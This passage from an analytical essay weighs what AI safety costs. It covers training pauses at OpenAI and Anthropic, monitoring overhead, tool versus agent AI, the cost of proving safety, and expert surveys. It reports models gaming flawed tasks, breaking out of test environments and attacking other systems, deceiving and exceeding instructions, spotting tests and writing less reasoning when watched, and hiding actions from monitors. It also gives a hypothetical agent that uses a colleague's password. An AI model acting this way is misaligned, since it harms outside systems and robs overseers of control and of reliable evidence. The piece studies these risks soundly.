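The salaries were probably a small part of the cost. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), 150 of them cost about $19 million over three months. The product features they would otherwise have built could have been worth much more. Only some of the cost belongs in the safety tax, because Anthropic also had commercial reasons for this work. It would lose money if someone stole its models or its service became unreliable.

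The same is true of Anthropic's repairs to its training tasks. In February, it discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. By April, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them, so it stopped making changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use that month, some because a model could cheat on them and others because they were broken. Fixing a broken task may make a model more capable as well as safer.

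To test what can happen without such repairs, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 sets of real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, more so than the same model before this training or the public Claude models.

This is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, so repairing them has some value. It does not show how much safer an ordinary model becomes when a developer repairs a tenth of its tasks. The repairs also did not prevent all serious misbehaviour, and Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents it reported in July.

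### Why growing revenue would not make the pauses free

A developer's revenue can keep growing during an expensive training pause because customers pay for models it has already trained. None of the training pauses cut off ChatGPT or Claude. A pause reduces revenue later, when the next model arrives late. It might raise revenue for a while if the developer used the spare computing power to serve more customers.

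Growth during a pause also has to be compared with the growth that would have happened without it. If a company's monthly revenue rises from $5 billion to $5.5 billion during a pause but would otherwise have reached $5.6 billion, the pause cost the company $100 million in revenue that month.

The two companies' interruptions also overlapped. Customers tired of waiting for a better OpenAI model could not count on Anthropic to be working at full speed, so each company probably lost fewer customers than it would have if the other had not slowed down too. Their sales in these months are therefore even weaker evidence of what a developer would lose by slowing down alone.

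OpenAI does say that pausing hurt its competitive position, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they delayed every later model by that much and the other two developers lost no time, OpenAI would lose about $14 billion in Gan's race model, again using an invented value of $1 trillion for leadership. The actual delay could be shorter, since OpenAI kept some work going, or longer, since the largest training run was on hold for more than the two weeks.

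The companies' own descriptions should also be treated with some caution. OpenAI had a reason to stress the sacrifice, because it mentioned the cost while arguing for shared standards that would stop careful companies from falling behind. But both companies also had a reason to reassure investors, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

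### Whether present methods are enough

The interruptions show that current safety methods have a cost. They may also show that those methods are insufficient, depending on what went wrong in each case.

The Hugging Face attack happened partly because OpenAI had not extended to its research the safeguards it was already using on public products. Its later tests suggest that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Extending them took time and computing power but did not require new methods. The September incident is less reassuring because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments.

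Outside evidence that the repairs have worked is also limited. During a pilot review, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its main safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

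GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that alignment methods are insufficient. On 1 September, OpenAI called its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model so far. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its instructions. A company can apparently make one model much better behaved and lose some of that progress in the next, within about a month. OpenAI's tests did catch the problem before release.

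OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection that range from isolated environments during research to safeguards on the released product. Using several layers makes sense when any one of them may fail, but each one costs money. *Path to Astra* warns that monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

### Whether the cost is bearable

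On a more optimistic view, the delays were short and the safeguards did not cancel out the gains from better models. OpenAI still released Astra within weeks of its first pause, and Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding security flaws and used less text to do it. Businesses often pay by the amount of text a model processes, so this work could become cheaper for them if the price per word did not rise too much.

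If the first pause began soon after 21 July, OpenAI had important training on hold for at least 25 of the 72 days up to 1 October, or about a third of the time. That was an unusual period, and some of the work, such as isolating research computers from the internet, should not need repeating in full. But if each new model brought problems on the same scale, even short pauses would slow development substantially.

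The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. These would ideally be full safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI restarted training three days after making the proposal.

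A regulator that required a full safety case could have paused the training for much longer, possibly until developers learned how to write one. The 11 days reflect only the delay needed to meet OpenAI's own standard. They are reasonable evidence that developers can bear the cost of repairs of this kind, but poor evidence of how much time and money it would take to make frontier models safe enough to satisfy their critics.

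### How far a company can judge its own models

A developer won't pause for a danger it doesn't notice, so the cost it reports also depends on how well it can judge its models. In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said it didn't need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

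The rating comes from people who know the models well and have information that outsiders lack. It also moved in a direction inconvenient for Anthropic. However, the company has since acknowledged that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the July incidents. It has added tests for the behaviour involved, but still calls the field "unsettled science" and finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

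Anthropic was also slow to notice the incidents. The earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The risk report covers only the period up to 15 July, before the review began.

The same report disclosed that some filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the document. The commentary adds that models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests of automated research. Those tests can therefore no longer measure how much more capable the next model is.

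The "low" rating may still be correct, but this evidence means that it could miss a serious fault, and that an outside assessor might have required a pause where Anthropic did not. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* accepts that the company must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparations in security, safeguards and alignment. Anthropic also planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

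### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely handle. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This suggests that a company which takes the dangers seriously still regarded an open-ended pause without a lead as too costly or too ineffective. A company that stops alone may lose customers, investors and staff. Even if it accepts those losses, it may find that the world is hardly safer, because its rivals continue. Gan's race model includes both effects. We can't tell from the change in policy whether cost or ineffectiveness mattered more to Anthropic, or how much it expected to lose.

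Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks in the summer and delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks. It says the decision to delay was independent of any safety incidents. These steps were shorter or narrower than the full halt it had once promised.

A developer loses less by holding back models when it is ahead of its competitors. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic far enough ahead to hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. But only one company can have such a lead at a time. If every developer adopted the same condition, those behind would keep training, and the leader would have to stop holding back as soon as they came close.

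Both companies now want an arrangement that would not depend on who is ahead. On 31 August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". OpenAI's more recent proposal would require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI points out that it had to decide on its own pause without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards. However, InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

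## Arguments and expert opinion on whether a cheap safe technique will be found

OpenAI and Anthropic want arrangements that would make every developer bear the cost of safety, whereas a cheap safe technique would lower that cost. Nobody can measure a technique that doesn't exist yet, so people base their predictions about it on how companies and AI systems behave and on what happened with other technologies.

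### Safety that sells

Developers have a commercial reason to fix some safety problems, because an assistant that ignores instructions, invents facts or insults people is hard to sell. Training on human ratings made InstructGPT better behaved and far more popular than GPT-3. Few businesses would have bought an early version of GPT-4 that was trained only to be helpful, which OpenAI let volunteers test before the model's release. Nathan Labenz, one of the volunteers, found it totally amoral, and at one point it suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress.

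Amodei has made a similar case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. The law also requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, which they can't do without understanding how the model reached them. A method that explained models better would therefore open new markets as well as help researchers find dangerous behaviour.

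Responsible practices can also attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few people have done so. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but may be exaggerated, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices.

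The main reply is that buyers reward only the safety they can see. As in the earlier example of the three sellers, a company that pays for reliability but not for the protection of outsiders can undercut one that pays for both. Some dangerous behaviour even pleases customers. For example, a manager might ask an AI agent for a report by five o'clock when the agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. If the manager sees only the finished report, they will prefer an agent that found and used a colleague's password to deliver on time over one that stopped to ask and missed the deadline.

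The developers' conduct also suggests that safety is not always profitable. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, which it would not have needed to do if the safer choice had also been the more profitable one. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* notes that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, an option it would hardly need if its own safeguards cost nothing.

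Karpf (2026) claims in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. This claim is too sweeping, since the two coincided in the case of InstructGPT. But they coincide most reliably when a fault annoys customers, and most of the faults that lead people to propose restrictions do not.

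### Expensive safeguards on a few tasks

A safeguard can be expensive each time and still cheap overall if developers rarely need it. Suppose an AI company performs 100 tasks that cost $1 each, and only one of them could lead to a catastrophe. If doing that task safely costs ten times as much, the company spends $99 on the harmless tasks and $10 on the dangerous one. Its total cost rises from $100 to $109, or by 9 percent. In general,

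rise in total cost = share of tasks that need the safeguard × (cost multiple − 1)

| Share of tasks that need the safeguard | Safeguard makes each task cost 10 times as much | Safeguard makes each task cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 5% | 45% | 495% |

The extra money could pay for several models to check each action, for a person to review it, or for a model that researchers have vetted more thoroughly. A company might accept these costs for work on a power grid, even if it would never accept them for every customer's request.

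The calculation assumes that someone can tell which tasks are dangerous. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Harmless tasks are 99 times as common, so most of the 5.9 percent of tasks it flags are false alarms. Total cost then rises by 53 percent instead of 9 percent, and one dangerous task in 20 still goes ahead without the safeguard. If the detector wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of harmless tasks, total cost rises by 13 percent.

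Running the detector also costs money. The 20 percent overhead of OpenAI's monitoring is more than twice the 9 percent in the example.

People may also look for danger in the wrong places. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, draws this lesson from Anthropic's own safety policies. He thinks a company that fixes a list of requirements in advance may well devote 95 percent of its compliance effort to items that turn out to matter little, and discover that the list omitted some of the biggest risks. Anyone sorting Anthropic's tests by danger could easily have misclassified the ones in which its models later broke into real computer systems, because the test environment was not supposed to have internet access.

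Companies can reduce this problem by deciding in advance where dangerous actions can happen. Most firms give only a few trusted employees access to the company's bank account, and everyone else sends them requests. Similarly, most AI agents could work without the passwords needed to move money or change a model's training, and send requests to a slower, heavily checked agent. The company would then need to guard only those few points of access. This works less well when information itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, or when an agent can find a way around the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did in its tests.

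The cost to particular customers can also be much higher than the average. A security firm that uses AI to look for weaknesses in banks' computer systems might give its supplier only dangerous tasks, and so face a tenfold price increase. A supplier without the safeguard could easily win its business. The safe supplier could spread the cost over all its customers, but then a competitor that handled only harmless tasks could charge everyone else about 8 percent less.

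This matters less for a developer's own work, where it has no customers to lose. Training and modifying frontier models is an obvious candidate for expensive safeguards, but it uses much more than 1 percent of a leading developer's computing power, so the average cost would be higher than in the example.

### AI systems as safety researchers

AI might make safety cheaper by doing more of the research, as several developers hope. Experiments by Chen and colleagues give this some support, since Claude found partial remedies for ten known faults at about the price of a day's work by one researcher.

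Amodei wrote in September that current models are valuable to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November he added that AI systems would probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

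However, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk, so Jones and Gan had to assume its effect. Chen and colleagues measured test scores instead, and it is unclear how these relate to risk. If a new training method raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 80 percent, the chance of a catastrophe might fall by half or not at all.

AI also speeds up the capability research that creates the danger. Suppose that at today's pace safety researchers need six years to learn how to control a certain kind of system, and developers need three years to build it. If AI doubles the speed of both, the safety work takes three years and developers finish the system in one and a half. The wait for a safety method is shorter, but the safety work is still only half done when the system is built. Safety research would have to speed up twice as much as capability research to finish in time.

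That could be difficult if safety research depends more on human judgment. Suppose people have to do a fifth of the work because they don't trust AI with it. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project can't go more than five times as fast. People could hand over the remaining fifth, but they would then be relying on systems whose safety they were still trying to establish.

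Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, doubts that a year or two would be enough to work out with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Even accounting for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI, he thinks that making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years, though this estimate is a judgment not based on measurement. The blogger thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

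The measures Anthropic has taken so far would gain much less time than Amodei wants. One of them is a 14-day waiting period before the company uses a new model to help build later ones. The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate that keeping this policy throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay in the first stage of training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, safety research would have to become much faster to achieve in the time available what Amodei expects it to achieve in a year or two.

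### How substitutes for CFCs became cheap

Optimists can point to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics cleaning. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Countries phased them out at modest cost because manufacturers found substitutes. How useful this precedent is for AI depends partly on whether the substitutes came before the rules.

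The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The ban cost little because manufacturers could already use hand pumps or cheap hydrocarbon gases instead.

By contrast, companies mass-produced the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners only after countries agreed to restrict CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, because they would have cost more and no rule obliged anyone to buy them. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. In 1987, countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Factories began producing the replacement, HFC-134a, in the early 1990s, although chemists had known of the compound long before.

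Costs then fell below expectations. In *Polluted Data*, Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges (1997) report that in 1988 officials expected a 50 percent cut in CFC production to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal was to end production entirely, and sooner, yet the estimate had fallen to $2.45. HFC-134a cost several times as much per kilogram as the CFC it replaced, but the refrigerant is only a small part of a refrigerator's price.

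The history of refrigerants therefore gives little reason to wait for a cheap safe technique before restricting AI. DuPont abandoned a safer but more expensive product, much as the safe seller in the earlier example might drop its safeguards. It resumed the work when it expected regulation. This history is better evidence that a restriction can make safety cheaper by giving companies a reason to invest in it.

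Even so, a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a substitute. Countries later used the Montreal Protocol to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages the ozone layer. Some American strawberry growers had no adequate replacement and kept using the pesticide under exemptions for about ten years after the 2005 deadline.

Chemists could also predict from HFC-134a's formula that it would not damage the ozone layer, because they knew that the chlorine in CFCs was destroying ozone and HFC-134a contains none. AI researchers have no comparable way to predict whether a training method will make a much stronger model safe. HFC-134a also turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut back on it and similar chemicals.

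### The price of limiting autonomy

One way to make AI safer is to stop it from acting on its own. A tool AI answers questions or recommends actions for people to carry out, while an agent AI acts by itself. A map application that suggests a route is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. If tools were as useful as agents, developers could avoid many of the dangers of autonomous AI at no cost.

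Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues that AIs that only advise people will lose to AIs that act on their own. The argument is partly economic. Customers want a task done, and advice is only a means to that. Human oversight also slows decisions. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the software can never make the program more than twice as fast.

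The handicap therefore grows as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to do a task and a person takes ten minutes to check the result. Skipping the check doubles the speed. If the system needs only six seconds, skipping the check makes the work about 100 times as fast. A safety tax that looks tolerable today could become prohibitive even if the safeguard doesn't change.

Human checks may also become less useful. Branwen describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first the human players improved on the computers' choices, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People who trust a tool may also stop checking its advice, so that it directs their actions almost as an agent would.

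Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. An agent can also just answer questions, as a tool does, so in principle the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This assumes that the agent learns to recognize when acting doesn't help.

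Two other essays give reasons to doubt that a powerful AI tool would remain a tool. *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI tool asked for the best plan may recommend carrying out the plan itself, since it is its owner's most effective resource. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test.

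The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is more hopeful. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio expects it to speed up science, including AI safety research.

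The Scientist AI could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that an action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high. This avoids much of Branwen's economic objection, because the agent would not have to wait for a person. The tax would mainly be the computing power needed for the estimates. It would be 10 percent if checking an action took a tenth as much computing power as choosing it, and 100 percent if checking took as much as choosing.

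It is unclear whether the check can be cheap. To foresee the harm in a clever agent's plan, the Scientist AI may need to understand the world about as well as the agent does. Branwen's claim about intelligence suggests that this would be harder for a system that can't act. In Bengio's favour, language models have gained much of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, which doesn't require them to act. But reinforcement learning, which rewards models for what they do, has contributed a lot to recent gains in reasoning and in long tasks.

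A Scientist AI would also be easy to misuse. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out each answer. Its owner would therefore have to control who could use it and for what. Bengio's 2025 paper is a research plan and has no results from such a system that could be used to estimate the tax.

### Whether methods will work on stronger models

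Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism is that researchers have to develop safety methods on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, then rely on those methods with systems strong enough to cause one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people learn most technologies by making mistakes and correcting them, but could not recover from the first serious mistake with a system capable of killing everyone.

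A model that is too weak to escape human control gains nothing by trying, so it may cooperate for as long as resistance would fail. Researchers would see years of good behaviour and conclude that their training had worked. The training could then fail once the model became able to escape, even if its goals had not changed.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, disagrees. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), she and Quintin Pope point out that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, and can run it in the same situation thousands of times. Parents don't have that much control over their children, yet most children grow up to share their parents' basic values. Belrose and Pope also argue that models should learn ordinary human values early in training, before they are capable enough to deceive anyone. In a debate that year, Belrose put the existential risk from a technical failure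 of alignment at 1 or 2 percent.

If Belrose is right, the technique that makes AI safe at no extra cost may be little more than the training developers already do to make models useful. Her critics reply that this training teaches a model to play a pleasant character, and that a model can understand what people want without adopting it as a goal. They expected models to become good at understanding people and still considered such models dangerous.

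Events since 2023 give each side some support. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although they had received much more safety training than the models of 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the view that control is easy. OpenAI then corrected the fault in GPT-6 Astra, at least under test conditions, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in other ways. None of these models was strong enough to test Yudkowsky's prediction about systems that people can no longer stop.

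Belrose also opposed a pause because she thought alignment researchers needed powerful models to study. In her view, their theoretical work before GPT-3 had achieved little, and a pause would return them to speculation. Amodei agrees that researchers needed more powerful models, and compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers now have plenty to learn from them.

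A pause that left existing models available for research would therefore avoid much of Belrose's objection. But it would not let researchers test their methods on stronger models, since nobody would be training any. Belrose also had an objection to a worldwide pause that does not depend on alignment being easy. She estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance that a successful worldwide pause would lead to tyranny, mainly because she thought enforcing it would require a global government.

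### The cost of proof

Making a system safe may be cheaper than proving that it is safe. Suppose researchers want to show that an agent causes a serious accident in fewer than one task in a million. If they run n independent tests and see no accident, they can be 95 percent confident of this only when

n ≥ 3 ÷ (highest acceptable accident rate)

Proving that the agent is safe would take about 3 million tests without an accident. At $5 a test, that would cost $15 million. If the safety training cost $1 million, the testing would cost 15 times as much.

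For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, $15 million is not much. Time could be a bigger problem. A developer that can run 100,000 tests a day needs a month to run 3 million, and may have to start again whenever it changes the model. Testing alone cannot show that much rarer accidents are rare enough. Showing that an aircraft meets the standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours of flying, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation engineers rely instead on what they know about each part and on backup systems. AI researchers understand much less about how a model's parts produce its behaviour.

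The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, running 3 million more tests of the same kind doesn't show how it will behave elsewhere.

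Letting outsiders check the work adds to the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. But thezvi reports that the evaluators have received less, because the companies want to protect trade secrets and full access is expensive and inconvenient. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that those supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, and that independent evaluators have no such power behind them.

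Letting a regulator block dangerous models would also create costs. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks disputes over its decisions are unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is still too immature to settle them. A developer whose safety technique cost nothing might still have to wait months while experts argued about whether it worked.

Better tools could reduce the cost of proving that a model is safe. If researchers could read a model's intentions directly from its internal activity, they would need far fewer tests, and the same tools might work on many models. Interpretability research could therefore reduce the cost of restricting AI more than another training method whose improvements to behaviour nobody can verify.

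### Surveys of researchers

Grace and colleagues, whose figures on existential risk Jones used, ran the largest survey with a question about how hard alignment is. In late 2023 they contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 took part, about 15 percent of those contacted.

Some of the participants read a description of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He explains that a highly capable system may pursue a goal that doesn't quite match human values, and may protect itself and acquire resources to achieve it. Grace and colleagues then asked how hard this problem was compared with other problems in AI. Of those asked, 36 percent said it was "harder" and another 21 percent said "much harder." A small majority also considered it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but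 participants did not generally think that working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other problems.

These answers are about the difficulty of finding a solution, which can differ greatly from the cost of using one. Mathematicians took a very long time to invent the encryption that protects online payments, but using it now costs almost nothing. A majority could therefore think alignment is hard and still expect a solution to be cheap to use. The survey is also three years old, and most of the people contacted did not reply, so those with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

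People who work on AI risk have given more direct estimates of failure. Rob Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 of them in 2021, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent. The sample is small, and people who think the danger is slight are less likely to choose this kind of work. The answers also depend on both how hard alignment is and whether developers will use a solution.

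Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources. The disagreement may therefore partly reflect how familiar the experts were with the arguments about AI risk.

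None of these three surveys asked what a safe system would cost. A more useful survey would ask researchers how likely they think it is that some method could make a model of a given strength safe, and how much extra computing power, delay and lost ability they would expect from the least burdensome one. The first question is needed because someone who expects no method to work can't sensibly answer the second.
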